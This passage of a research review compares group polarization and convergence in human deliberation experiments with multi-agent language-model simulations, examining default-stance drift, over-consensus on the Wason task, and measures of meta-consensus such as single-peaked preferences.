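*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, reports an experiment with 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. People from the two cities met separately and discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Opinions within the groups also became more alike. The participants' anonymous answers shifted too, so they were not just conforming in public. The sample was small and came from only two cities, but the result is much easier to interpret because the experiment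 included groups leaning each way on the same questions.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a much larger experiment that mainly tested whether people have better discussions after talking to a chatbot that asks neutral questions about their views. The experiment put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three. Each group spent ten minutes discussing one of three policies by text chat: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people on Medicaid to work or study, or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

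The researchers tried to put at least one supporter and one opponent in every group. On two of the policies, opinion among the participants was too lopsided for that, so 88 groups had no members with opposing views. Li and colleagues measured extremity as the distance from the midpoint of a seven-point scale, which can range from 0 to 3:

| | Groups | Extremity before discussion | Extremity after | Change |
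|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided groups | 88 | 2.08 | 2.39 | +0.32 |
| Mixed groups | 303 | 1.92 | 1.96 | +0.04 |

The increase in the one-sided groups was about a third of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The small increase in the mixed groups was not statistically significant.

Answering the same question repeatedly does not seem to explain the result. Some participants gave their opinion before and after watching an unrelated video, and then joined the discussion. In the one-sided groups, these participants' extremity rose by only about 0.02 during the video, but by 0.36 during the discussion. The chatbot, which encouraged people to consider opposing reasons, did little to prevent the shift. In one-sided groups whose members had used it, extremity still rose by 0.24 during the discussion, which was not significantly less than in the other groups.

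However, Li and colleagues did this analysis after the fact and did not randomly assign people to one-sided or mixed groups. More than half of the groups on public broadcasting were one-sided, compared with about a sixth of those on facial recognition, so the comparison partly reflects differences between topics. After adjusting for topic, starting opinion and demographics, they still found that extremity rose by 0.23 points more in the one-sided groups. The adjustment may not remove every general trend, though. For example, participants as a whole became 0.34 points less favorable to facial recognition, much as simulated agents drift towards a default stance. A group that began opposed to facial recognition would have become more extreme just by following that trend.

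Members of mixed groups did not become more extreme on average. This result does not show whether a group with two supporters and one opponent moved further towards support, because extremity does not measure the direction in which each person moves.

### Like-minded groups that did not polarize

In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) looked for polarization in the small groups of real Deliberative Polls, analyzing 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue from 21 polls. A group polarizes when its average moves towards the end of the scale it was already closer to. They found no strong or regular movement of that kind, and the slight pattern they did find was towards moderation.

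This is consistent with the Colorado results. If persuasive arguments cause most polarization, a Deliberative Poll's random groups, balanced materials and moderators should all weaken it.

In a Finnish experiment, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015, *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?*) sorted people by their attitudes to immigration and had them discuss it in moderated groups, some like-minded and some mixed. People with anti-immigrant attitudes became more tolerant, even in groups where everyone shared those attitudes. In a later Finnish experiment, Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019) compared like-minded groups that talked freely with like-minded groups that had a facilitator and discussion rules. Only the groups that talked freely polarized.

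In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2019), Becker, Porter and Centola asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions that the parties tend to answer differently. Participants then saw estimates from other members of their party and could revise their own. The estimates became more accurate, and the two parties' answers moved closer together. But participants saw only numbers and did not exchange arguments, and the questions had correct answers that people could approach from either side. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how like-minded people discuss what a government should do.

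Together, the studies suggest that polarization is common when like-minded people talk freely about a policy, and that balanced information and moderation can prevent or reverse it. Simulated agents should therefore polarize when they represent the Colorado groups, but hardly polarize when they represent a Deliberative Poll's small groups.

The persuasive-arguments account also suggests that supplying the missing arguments could help groups that lack diversity. Fulay and Roy tried this with 19 students who were already committed to sustainability and discussing their university's climate plans. A language model listened to the discussion and presented the concerns of people who were absent, such as the owner of a small local business. The students found this useful, and two groups added questions about the effects on small businesses to their lists for an expert panel. Fulay and Roy did not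 measure whether the intervention reduced polarization.

### Four agents at 0, 1, 2 and 3

Liu and colleagues modeled one of their simulations on Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiment. Four agents start with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the scale from -3 to +3, discuss a question until they agree, and then each give a new rating. If the agents behave like the French students, their average should rise above 1.5.

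The group's average fell slightly instead of rising, by a mean of 0.09 points over 24 runs with three models. In 21 of the runs, the final average was between 1 and 2, as expected if the agents had compromised. The standard deviation of the change across runs was 0.56, which implies a 90 percent interval of roughly -0.28 to +0.10 for the mean change. A shift as large as the +0.32 that Li and colleagues found in people, on a scale with the same number of points, is therefore very unlikely in this simulation, though a small amount of polarization is still possible.

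Liu and colleagues then added one sentence to every agent's profile, based on a theory of what strengthens or weakens polarization. The table shows how much each sentence changed the shift, compared with the same simulation without it. The discussions without an added sentence averaged 2.5 speaking turns.

| What the sentence tells the agent | Predicted effect on polarization | Change in the shift | Speaking turns |
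|---|---|---|---|
| Say what you really think rather than settle in the middle | More | +0.09 | 6.2 |
| New arguments persuade you more easily | More | +0.19 | 2.3 |
| You care about the question | More | -0.08 | 3.8 |
| This is a question of fact, not opinion | More | -0.03 | 2.8 |
| You do not want to hold the group up | Less | -0.23 | 2.3 |

Only the last sentence had an effect clearly different from zero. Telling agents to say what they think made the discussions two and a half times as long but hardly changed their outcome. The 90 percent interval for the effect of the sentence about new arguments, roughly -0.02 to +0.40, only just includes zero, so more runs might have shown that this sentence increases polarization.

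This is only a weak test of the persuasive-arguments account. Telling an agent that new arguments persuade it does not give the other agents any new arguments to offer. The discussions were also too short for many arguments to come up. And the agents had to reach agreement, which may push a model toward a middle position, although Moscovici and Zavalloni's students also had to agree and still polarized.

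Another problem is that Liu and colleagues ran only groups that leaned in favor and did not measure what the models answer without a persona. If that default stance was below 1.5, it could have pulled the agents down while the discussion pushed them up. The result also depended on the prompt. One wording of the agents' profiles gave an average shift of -0.44.

### Six agents that all agree

Jang and colleagues ran both unanimous and evenly divided groups. For the unanimous groups, they selected six agents that had all chosen the same option in the first survey, then ran the usual three rounds without reminding the agents of their choice. A like-minded human group should keep its position in these conditions. But on six of the seven questions, the GPT-6-sol groups ended with similar majorities whether all, half or none of their agents had initially supported the first option. Some groups ended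 with a majority for an option that none of their members had initially chosen.

They repeated the test with two other models on three questions. The table shows the average number of agents, out of six, that chose the first option at the end. The last column shows the model's answer without a persona, converted to the same scale.

| Model and first option | All six chose it at the start | Three did | None did | Without a persona |
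|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, renewable technology | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, more childcare support | 6.0 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, easier housing loans | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6-luna, renewable technology | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| GPT-6-luna, more childcare support | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.2 |

All of GPT-6-luna's groups ended unanimously in favor of more childcare support, even those in which no agent supported it at first. Human groups sometimes become more moderate, but a complete reversal by six people who agreed with one another would be very surprising. On housing loans, GPT-4.1-mini's groups that started with no supporters ended with more supporters than those that started with six.

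The starting position did matter in some cases. GPT-6-luna's groups on renewable technology ended with an average of 2.3 to 6 supporters, depending on how many they started with. These averages come from at most four unanimous groups on each side, so small differences in the table mean little.

The default stance explains only some of the groups' final positions. GPT-4.1-mini never chose easier housing loans without a persona, but about four of its six agents chose them after a discussion. Its groups discussing renewable technology all ended far below its default stance of 5.9. Something else in the prompts, the personas or the agents' messages must have produced these outcomes.

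However, this experiment could not have detected group polarization, because the agents chose between two options and did not rate how strongly they felt. When all six agents started with the same choice, the survey could only record changes away from it. The experiment shows that a unanimous group of agents often fails to keep its position, but not what happens to the strength of opinion in groups that do keep it.

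### Twenty-five agents, together and alone

Of the three teams, only Fadel, Fahs and colleagues reported that discussion made agents more extreme (*Redundancy Is Not Independence*, 2026). The team used three small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each run, 25 agents spent ten rounds discussing abortion, climate policy, immigration, or whether politics should move to the left. Twelve agents started in favor, twelve against and one neutral. The agents wrote short texts, and a different model rated each text from -1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for).

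Fadel and colleagues ran every set of agents both in groups and solo, with each solo agent writing without seeing the others' messages. Both kinds of run shared the same first round, so any difference between them arose later. There were more group runs (108) than solo runs (36) because the group runs varied which agents could read one another's messages.

| | Round 1 | Round 10, alone | Round 10, in groups |
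|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from neutral | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Variance of the ratings | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.08 to 0.17, depending on the network |

Agents tended to become more extreme in groups and milder when alone. The average distance from neutral rose in 69 of the 108 group runs but in only 3 of the 36 solo runs. In 53 of the group runs, every agent that still held a position ended on the same side, and in 21 of those, all 25 agents ended at the same extreme. Because the solo agents also wrote about the topic for ten rounds, writing alone can't explain why agents in groups became more extreme.

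Part of the decline in the solo runs may come from the prompts. Only the first prompt includes an instruction to match the strength of wording to the assigned position, so the agents might have used milder language afterwards anyway. The groups received the same instruction, though, and still ended 0.18 points further from neutral than the solo agents. Thirteen of the 25 agents were also told that they have confirmation bias, meaning they more readily believe information that supports their views. This may also have affected the results, but Fadel and colleagues did not run the groups without it.

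Their result is not group polarization as psychologists define it, because the groups started balanced and had no lean to strengthen. Fadel and colleagues point out that simple averaging would have left a balanced group near neutral. The groups may have moved to one side because a few agents happened to switch early on, so that every agent then read more arguments for the larger side, which won over still more agents. Or the model may have favored one side from the start, and the discussion amplified that preference.

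If reinforcement alone causes the drift, repeated runs with the same model and topic should end in favor sometimes and against other times, whereas a strong default stance should bring almost every run to the same side. Fadel and colleagues measured how far each group's average ended from neutral but ignored the direction, and they did not compare the agents' drift with the model's own position, so their results do not settle which explanation is right.

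They also tested a procedure that does some of a human moderator's work. It removes names, groups the arguments by side, repeats recent arguments for a side that has almost disappeared, and tells agents that the number of arguments is not a reason to change their minds. Agents whose opinions have stopped changing also hear from a devil's advocate. With this procedure, only 5 of 108 runs ended with every agent on one side, and agents were less extreme than in the ordinary discussion in 91 runs. This resembles the Finnish finding that rules and facilitators prevent polarization. But the procedure also accepts a change of opinion only if the agent moves in the same direction whichever side's arguments it reads first, and counts only the smaller of the two movements. Some of the reduction in extremity therefore comes from this rule rather than from better discussion.

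### How the three results fit together

| | Lean at the start | Could the survey show a stronger lean? | Length of the discussion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | For | Yes, by up to 1.5 points | 2.5 speaking turns on average | Almost no change |
| Jang and colleagues | For, against or none | Not in the unanimous groups | 18 turns | Similar endpoints on most questions |
| Fadel and colleagues | None | No lean to strengthen | 10 rounds of 25 agents | More extreme, often all on one side |

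All three results can be true because each team asked a different question. Liu and colleagues tested whether a moderate lean grows during a short discussion, Jang and colleagues tested whether a starting position survives, and Fadel and colleagues tested whether a balanced group stays balanced.

The results also fit a single account in which agents move simultaneously towards one another, towards positions that the model and its prompts favor, and towards the side that dominates the transcript. Liu and colleagues' discussions were brief, so the agents would have moved towards one another and compromised before the other influences had much effect. Jang and colleagues did not remind agents of their initial choices, so the agents could move more easily to the positions that the model favors. Fadel and colleagues' agents read one another's arguments for much longer, which gave a small majority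 time to grow. This account is speculative because the teams also used different models and topics, and nobody has varied these conditions one at a time.

Researchers can easily mistake drift towards a favored position, or growth of the majority, for group polarization. If simulated environmentalists become more committed to renewable energy, the group may look like a realistic echo chamber, but the same model might also have moved a group of skeptics towards renewable energy.

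### A test that could tell them apart

The way to separate polarization from drift is to run mirror-image groups. Alongside the agents that start at 0, 1, 2 and 3, researchers would run a group that starts at 0, -1, -2 and -3 on the same question. The two averages begin three points apart. The table shows where they would end under different assumptions, for a model whose default stance is strongly in favor:

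| What happens | Group that starts at +1.5 | Group that starts at -1.5 | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members only move closer together | +1.5 | -1.5 | 3 |
| Each group polarizes by 0.5 | +2 | -2 | 4 |
| Each agent moves halfway to a default stance of +3 | +2.25 | +0.75 | 1.5 |
| Each group polarizes by 0.5, and the default stance adds 0.6 | +2.6 | -1.4 | 4 |

The group that starts in favor moves up in three of the four cases, so its movement alone is not enough to distinguish polarization from drift. Measuring the gap between the groups is more informative, because the gap grows if they polarize and shrinks if both drift towards the same position.

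The last row shows that a test with only one group can also miss real polarization. Discussion pushes the group that leans against half a point away from the middle, but the default stance pulls it back slightly further, so it ends 0.1 points closer to the middle than it started. Liu and colleagues observed a shift of about this size. Their agents may not have polarized at all, or they may have polarized while a default stance hid the effect.

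Each group would also need a sealed monologue with the same agents as a control. The researchers would have to measure the default stance on the same scale and include both questions where it is favorable and questions where it is unfavorable. Otherwise, a general tendency to agree with proposals could be mistaken for a default stance on each one.

If results varied as much between runs as they did for Liu and colleagues, such a test would need only 24 groups leaning each way to detect a shift of 0.32 points about 80% of the time. Comparing each group with an equally variable monologue would take about twice as many groups.

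None of the three teams ran this test, and it is unclear whether anyone has. Jang and colleagues came closest. They used unanimous groups on both sides and measured the default stance, and they could complete the design by having agents rate how strongly they hold their positions. The Colorado experiment would be a natural human benchmark, because like-minded groups on both sides discussed the same three issues and moved in opposite directions.

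## Do simulated groups agree too much

Human groups usually keep much of their disagreement. In the two online Deliberative Polls that Stanford ran with Meta, the variance of opinion fell by a median of only 4 percent in one and 9 percent in the other. Simulated groups often converge much more. The best evidence that they agree too much comes from questions with a correct or widely accepted answer. The evidence is thinner and less consistent for questions of value, which matter most for learning what people would think after reflection.

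### How scoring changes the human figure

A group converges when its members' opinions become less spread out, and it reaches full consensus when all its members give the same final answer. Four people whose ratings move from 1, 3, 5 and 7 to 3, 4, 4 and 5 have converged a lot (their standard deviation falls from 2.2 to 0.7) without reaching consensus. Full consensus is a fragile measure because it treats a group of five with one holdout the same as a group of five with five different answers.

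It also depends on whose answers count. Tengfei Shao, in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, scores the same 100 human groups, who discussed a logic puzzle by text chat, in four ways:

| Whose answers count | Groups | Full consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Every member's last recorded choice, even if they never posted | 100 | 24% |
| Answers that members actually submitted | 98 | 52% |
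| Members who posted at least one message | 100 | 57% |
| Every member, in groups where everyone posted | 45 | 51% |

The first figure is low because it counts the outdated choices of silent members. Agents could also stay silent, but only 0.2 percent did, compared with about a fifth of the people. The last row is therefore the fairest benchmark for simulated groups.

### One hundred groups and four cards

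The puzzle is the Wason selection task. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and they show, for example, A, K, 4 and 7. Participants must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Turning over the 4 doesn't help, since the rule doesn't say what must be behind an even number. Only 11 percent of the participants had the right answer before the discussion, and 33 percent had it afterwards.

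Tengfei Shao created one agent for each participant, gave it that person's first answer, and told it to reason from that answer and defend it. The prompts contained the cards and the rule but not the solution. Without a starting answer, the model would usually have solved the puzzle, and the simulation would have measured its skill at logic. Shao ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in a chat mode and in a reasoning mode. He used 400 other groups to choose the settings and registered the plan before simulating these 100.

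In the 45 groups where everyone had posted, 51 percent of the human groups reached full consensus, compared with 85 percent of the simulated groups in chat mode and 96 percent in reasoning mode. The 95 percent intervals for these gaps are 19 to 49 points and 30 to 59 points. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, which would normally be a reason for caution, but scoring people by their submitted answers gives almost the same gaps, 34 and 44 points. Using the 24 percent figure would have nearly doubled the gap for chat mode, to 62 points.

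The simulated discussions normally stopped once everyone agreed, which might have made a temporary agreement final. When Shao removed that rule, the consensus rates were still 87 and 100 percent. With a different model, Qwen3-14B, 66 percent of all 100 groups reached consensus. That is far above the human rate of 24 percent, but only 9 to 14 points above the human rates that leave out silent members, so how much simulated groups over-agree probably depends a lot on the model.

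Instructing agents to defend their starting answers reduced agreement, but most groups still agreed. Without this instruction, 99 percent of chat groups and all reasoning groups agreed, compared with 82 and 96 percent with it. Repeating the agent's starting answer on every turn did not reduce agreement further (86 and 96 percent). In Jang and colleagues' policy debates, by contrast, a one-line reminder almost stopped agents from changing sides. The puzzle may be different because the model can work out a solution itself. In reasoning mode, 86 percent of the changes of answer were towards the correct cards.

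### Agreement without discussion and agreement on errors

Shao also ran the agents as sealed monologues. In a separate test, four ordinary words (maple, birch, lantern and candle) replaced the letters and numbers while the logic stayed the same, so that the model could not simply recall the famous answer. The table gives the share of all 100 groups that ended in each kind of consensus:

| | All right | All wrong | Total |
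|---|---|---|---|
| People, by last recorded choice | 11% | 13% | 24% |
| Chat mode, discussion | 54% | 32% | 86% |
| Chat mode, sealed monologues | 26% | 5% | 31% |
| Chat mode, reworded puzzle | 37% | 43% | 80% |
| Reasoning mode, discussion | 84% | 12% | 96% |
| Reasoning mode, sealed monologues | 91% | 0% | 91% |
| Reasoning mode, reworded puzzle | 25% | 74% | 99% |

The two modes reached similar totals in different ways. In chat mode, most of the agreement depended on agents reading one another's messages, which spread errors as well as solutions. In reasoning mode, the agents mostly solved the original puzzle separately and would have agreed without discussion. Discussion even led some of these groups to a wrong answer.

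On the reworded puzzle, the reasoning agents still agreed in nearly every group, but about three-quarters of the groups that agreed chose the wrong cards. Their agreement therefore doesn't depend on finding the right answer. Shao did not run sealed monologues on this puzzle, so it is unclear whether the agents talked one another into the error or each made the same mistake alone. The reworded rule is less natural, so the agents could all have misread it in the same way.

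### A classroom discussion with no right answer

Shao's supplement describes a small study in which the simulated groups agreed too little. Twenty Japanese students in five groups discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. Eight had job-hunting experience and twelve did not. Before they read the background material, the two sets of students differed by 2.59 points in their average answers to five survey questions. After the discussion, they differed by 0.60 points. Without repeated reminders of their starting opinions, the agents narrowed the gap by only about a third as much as the students did, ending about 1.9 points apart. Repeated reminders brought the agents closer together, although one would expect reminders to keep them apart.

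This is only a hint that simulated groups may agree too little on questions of opinion, since there were just 20 students and one simulated run per prompt. The agents also started from the students' answers after the reading, while the human figure includes the effect of the reading. The students still converged more when both are compared from the same starting point. The result does not directly contradict the one on the puzzle, because it uses a different measure. Two sets of students can become more alike on average while the members of each discussion group remain far apart.

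### Digital twins of 2,832 people

Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *DEBATE*. They recruited 2,832 people in the United States and put them in 708 online groups of four, each discussing one of 107 topics. Participants privately rated a statement on a six-point scale from -2.5 (certainly disagree) to +2.5 (certainly agree) and explained their rating. They then wrote a short public post and chatted with another member for four minutes. They repeated this with the other two members before giving a final private rating. The message count is 36,383 in the abstract but 30,707 in the text and tables, which is also the sum of the counts for the two sets of topics.

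The researchers built one agent as a twin of each participant. Its prompt included the person's demographic details, first rating, written explanation and first post. In the simulated polls of real deliberations, many agents started with opinions unlike those of the people they represented. This study gave its agents the participants' real starting opinions, which makes it a much better test of how opinions change from there.

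For each group, Chuang and colleagues measured

ΔSD = standard deviation after − standard deviation before

once for the public posts and once for the private ratings. If four members start at -1.5, -0.5, +0.5 and +1.5 and end at -0.5, -0.5, +0.5 and +0.5, ΔSD is about -0.6. In the human groups, the average was close to zero for both posts and private ratings. In the simulated groups, it was clearly negative for both, when the models had no extra training on human discussions. The agents moved together in what they reported privately as well as in what they said to each other.

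However, DEBATE's main comparison of spread uses only seven of its 107 topics. These seven come from a list of 64 statements with an accepted factual answer, and were chosen because people tend to disagree on them. They include whether the position of the planets at birth influences personality and whether a "body cleanse" removes toxins. Agents could converge on such statements because the model strongly favors the accepted answer. The other 100 topics include euthanasia and income equality, which are much closer to what a Deliberative Poll would discuss, but the main comparison leaves them out. Like the card puzzle, it is therefore weak evidence about value questions.

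The researchers also tested how well agents predict a participant's next message when they can read the real conversation up to that point. With GPT-5 mini, the stance of the agent's messages differed from that of the person's by 1.04 points on average. When agents generated the whole conversation themselves, the error rose to 1.28, and it rose for every other model tested too. Some of the mismatch therefore builds up because agents respond to other agents' messages, which are already less like human ones.

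### What fine-tuning improved

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on new examples. Chuang and colleagues tried two kinds with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the message the human participant wrote. In direct preference optimization, it learns to make the human message more likely relative to the one it would have generated.

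| Average stance error in full conversations | Before training | Supervised | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics not used in training | 1.68 | 1.47 | 1.36 |
| New groups, topics used in training | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.36 |

Both methods also brought the change in spread much closer to the human result. This is encouraging because neither method trained the model on the outcome of a whole discussion. Supervised training brought messages much closer to human length, while preference training hardly did.

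The fine-tuned agents still converged somewhat too much, and their changes of opinion still differed from people's, with an error of 1.36, more than one full step on the answer scale. Spread is also a flawed measure of the improvement. The average change in spread in the human groups was close to zero, so agents that never changed their minds would score almost perfectly. The change in spread alone therefore can't show whether fine-tuning made the agents respond to arguments more as people do or just made them harder to move.

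### Drift to the default stance

Simulated groups likely agree too much partly because all their agents move towards the same default stance. Taubenfeld and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024, with models that are now very old. They had three agents debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. One agent was a Republican, one was a Democrat, and the third, which represented the default stance, was told only "You are an American". The third agent hardly moved, while the partisans moved towards it. When the default stance was close to one party's position, the other party's agent made most of the concessions.

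The partisans still moved in the same direction without the default agent, so they were not simply following its arguments. Two Republicans talking to each other also became more moderate, and so did two Democrats, which can't be explained by compromise between opponents.

The researchers then changed the default stance by having Mistral 7B answer 100 political questions as a Republican, 20 times each, and training it on the answers. The default agent rated the seriousness of racism at 8.4 out of 10 before the training and between 1.9 and 5.1 afterwards, depending on how much of the model they adjusted. When they repeated the debates with unchanged personas, the partisan agents' ratings shifted with the default stance. This is good evidence that the default stance influences the partisan agents' ratings, though training on Republican answers may also have changed how the model plays each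 persona.

Drift can reduce the spread even if the agents ignore one another. In Fadel and colleagues' simulations, solo agents lost 44 percent of their variance on average, nearly all of it between the first and second rounds. In groups, the variance kept falling after that, and 98 of 108 groups ended with less variance than the same agents had alone. Judging by the average losses, between half and three fifths of the fall in the groups would have happened without conversation.

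The strength of the drift differs between models. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had three agents discuss which disease fits a list of symptoms. The probability that agents gave to the correct disease sometimes rose above any agent's starting value, which averaging cannot produce. The researchers therefore added a hidden opinion for each agent that keeps pulling on its answers, and tested whether hidden opinions estimated from some runs could predict how answers changed in another run. For Llama 3.1 70B, the hidden opinions explained 44 percent of the variation in these changes, compared with about 5 percent for averaging. They predicted no better than averaging for Qwen3-32B and much worse for gpt-oss-20b. Because the question is medical, this influence may be knowledge rather than opinion.

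### Readiness to agree

Agents may also agree too much because they give in to one another too easily. A standard way of measuring this is the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which a person's next opinion is

s × (weighted average of the group's current opinions) + (1 − s) × (the person's first opinion)

The number s, called susceptibility, is 0 for people who never move from their first opinion and 1 for people who are not anchored to it at all. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports average susceptibilities above 0.8 for every type of agent it covers. If four agents start at 0, 1, 2 and 3, have a susceptibility of 0.8 and weigh everyone equally, they settle at 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8, which reduces the standard deviation of their opinions by four fifths.

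However, agents that ignored one another and each moved 80 percent of the way to a default stance of 1.5 would end at the same ratings. A high susceptibility may therefore partly reflect this drift. Jang and colleagues also found that agents are less moved by an argument when it comes from another participant, which suggests that simple deference is not the whole explanation.

Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these influences. They ran conversations between two agents on 12 statements, with every combination of five starting opinions. They surveyed the agents on each statement and on its negation. Leaving out some details, they model the change in an agent's opinion in one round as

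a × (other agent − self) + b × (default stance − self) + c × (strong agreement − self)

The first term is the influence of the other agent, the second is drift, and the third is a habit of answering "agree" regardless of the statement. The negated statements reveal this habit, because an agent that agrees that Bach is a greater composer than Stravinsky should disagree with the statement that he is not.

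In this equation, the gap between the two agents is multiplied by 1 − 2a − b − c in each round. If a is 0.2, b is 0.3 and c is zero, a gap of 4 points shrinks to 1.2 after one round. If the agents ignore each other, a is zero as well, and the gap still shrinks to 2.8.

The default stance explained more of the opinion changes than any other single influence in all six models, and the other agent's influence came second in most of them. The tendency to agree was strong in Llama 3.1 8B, close to zero in GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, and reversed in Qwen2.5 7B, so it is too simple as a general explanation. The other agent mattered relatively more in GPT-4o mini and Grok, but Brockers and colleagues point out that these two models also changed their opinions least. The two models may therefore be less biased without being easier to persuade.

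### Facts that drop out of the discussion

A group can also lose its reasons for disagreeing. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 break 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 issues from news articles into short facts, and mark a fact as critical if leaving it out could change someone's judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no, then discussed the issue with the other agents for three rounds.

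When GPT-4.1 agents discussed the news issues and could all read one another's messages, 68 percent of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's message by the third round. When the agents did not interact over the three rounds, 19 percent disappeared. The losses in discussion were smaller with Gemini 3 (35 percent) and Qwen 3.5 (28 percent). The facts that remained tended to be more abstract than those that disappeared. The agents' positions also became more alike over the same rounds.

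Losing facts could push a group toward agreement, because if a minority's best evidence drops out of the messages, nothing in the later prompts supports its position. But when Wan and colleagues told agents to be stubborn, the agents kept much more of their disagreement, while hardly any more facts remained in the messages. So facts can disappear without the group converging, and it remains unclear how much their loss contributes when groups do converge.

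The measure is also strict, because it counts only what agents write in the latest round. People in meetings stop mentioning details too, and may see no need to repeat a fact they have heard twice. Without a human benchmark, it is hard to say how much of the loss is specific to language models.

Wan and colleagues also compared the final majority with the answer the model gave when asked directly. The two matched in 59 to 76 percent of cases, depending on the model, the type of issue and who could read whose messages. If both were evenly split between yes and no, they would match about half the time by chance. The result is consistent with groups drifting towards the model's default stance, but many discussions ended with a different majority.

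### When disagreement survives

The spread of positions in a group falls when agents move towards the same position, so it may not fall if they hardly move. In the conversations that Brockers and colleagues ran, the distance between agents shrank for five models but stayed about the same for Grok. Jang and colleagues' reminders had a similar effect by keeping agents on their original sides.

Opinions in a simulated group can even move further apart if the model favors different answers for different personas. In one of Jang and colleagues' tests, groups of agents that had all chosen renewable technology ended up almost evenly split. Experiments that use the Deliberative Reason Index, a score of how closely agreement on considerations tracks agreement on preferences, have also found growing differences of opinion. Whether a simulated group converges therefore depends partly on how the researchers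 assemble it, because an evenly divided group has more room to converge than a unanimous one.

How much agents agree also depends on who can read whom. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) reports that a population can stay divided when agents are mostly linked to others with similar opinions, because fewer opposing arguments reach each agent. In Fadel and colleagues' simulations, the final variance was 0.165 when each agent could read about six others in a loosely connected network, and 0.075 when everyone could read everyone. The two networks differed in both the number of links and their arrangement, so the comparison does not show which preserved the disagreement. A small group in a Deliberative Poll is more like the fully connected network, since all its members hear the same conversation.

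These results fit the over-convergence on the card puzzle and in DEBATE, where the agents started divided, read opposing views and discussed questions on which the model probably favored one answer. They also mean a designer can raise the final disagreement to a human level just by choosing a model whose agents change their views less easily or by telling the agents to be stubborn. Wan and colleagues' stubborn agents could match that level while losing most of the facts that gave them something to disagree about.

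## Meta-consensus and how it is measured

The amount of disagreement in a group does not show whether its members share an understanding of which considerations matter and how they bear on the options. Researchers have used two quite different measures to look for this shared understanding, called meta-consensus, in human groups.

### Disagreeing about the same thing

Suppose a town is deciding whether to close its main street to cars. Maya and Lena both believe that closing it would prevent accidents but make the pharmacy harder to reach for people who can't walk far. Maya wants the street closed because she cares more about accidents, while Lena wants it left open because she cares more about access. Both know that they disagree because their priorities differ. If the town offered a free shuttle to the pharmacy, both would expect Lena to become more willing to close the street.

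Maya and Lena would reach a consensus if they wanted the same policy, or a compromise if they settled for something like closing the street at weekends. They could do either without meta-consensus. For example, they could agree to close the street while each thought the other's reasons were absurd.

*Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2006) argues that a society can welcome differences in values, beliefs and preferences and still agree at a higher level. Normative meta-consensus is agreement on which values are legitimate. For example, Lena accepts that preventing accidents is a good reason even though she puts access first. Epistemic meta-consensus is agreement on which beliefs are credible and relevant. Preference meta-consensus is agreement on which options deserve consideration. Dryzek and Niemeyer add that it matters both what people agree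 on and how they came to agree. If a powerful group keeps an option off the agenda, for example, everyone may agree on the range of options for a bad reason.

*The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) describes meta-consensus as one of two outcomes that genuine deliberation should produce. The other is inter-subjective rationality, in which people who share most of their reasons want similar policies and people with very different reasons want different ones.

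### Options on a shared line

People can also agree on how the options relate to one another. Suppose three voters rank three ways of generating electricity:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Coal | Gas | Wind |
| Voter 2 | Gas | Wind | Coal |
| Voter 3 | Wind | Coal | Gas |

Two of the three members prefer coal to gas, two prefer gas to wind, and two prefer wind to coal. This is a majority cycle, also known as Condorcet's paradox. Whatever the group chooses, a majority would prefer another option, and whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the winner.

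The options form a line from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean: coal, gas, wind. A ranking is single-peaked on this line if, on each side of the voter's favorite, the voter prefers nearer options to more distant ones. With three options, this only requires that the voter doesn't rank the middle one last. Voters 1 and 2 meet this condition, but voter 3 ranks gas last. Reordering the line can't make all three rankings single-peaked, because whichever option is in the middle is some voter's last choice.

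If voter 3 decides that gas is cleaner than coal, her ranking becomes wind, gas, coal. Gas now beats both coal and wind by two votes to one, so the cycle is gone, although the voters still have three different first choices. More generally, if an odd number of voters have rankings that are all single-peaked on one line, one option beats every other. This option is the favorite of the middle voter when the voters are ordered by their favorites along the line. Against any option to its left, it wins the votes of the middle voter and everyone further right, who together are a majority. The same argument works for options to its right.

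Voter 3 may have had a good reason for her original ranking, though. Perhaps she wants to avoid imported fuel, and the country has coal and wind but no gas. Conitzer (2009), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, points out that cycles can return when options differ on two dimensions. A group whose rankings don't fit a single line may therefore still understand the issue well.

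### Thirteen issues in Deliberative Polls

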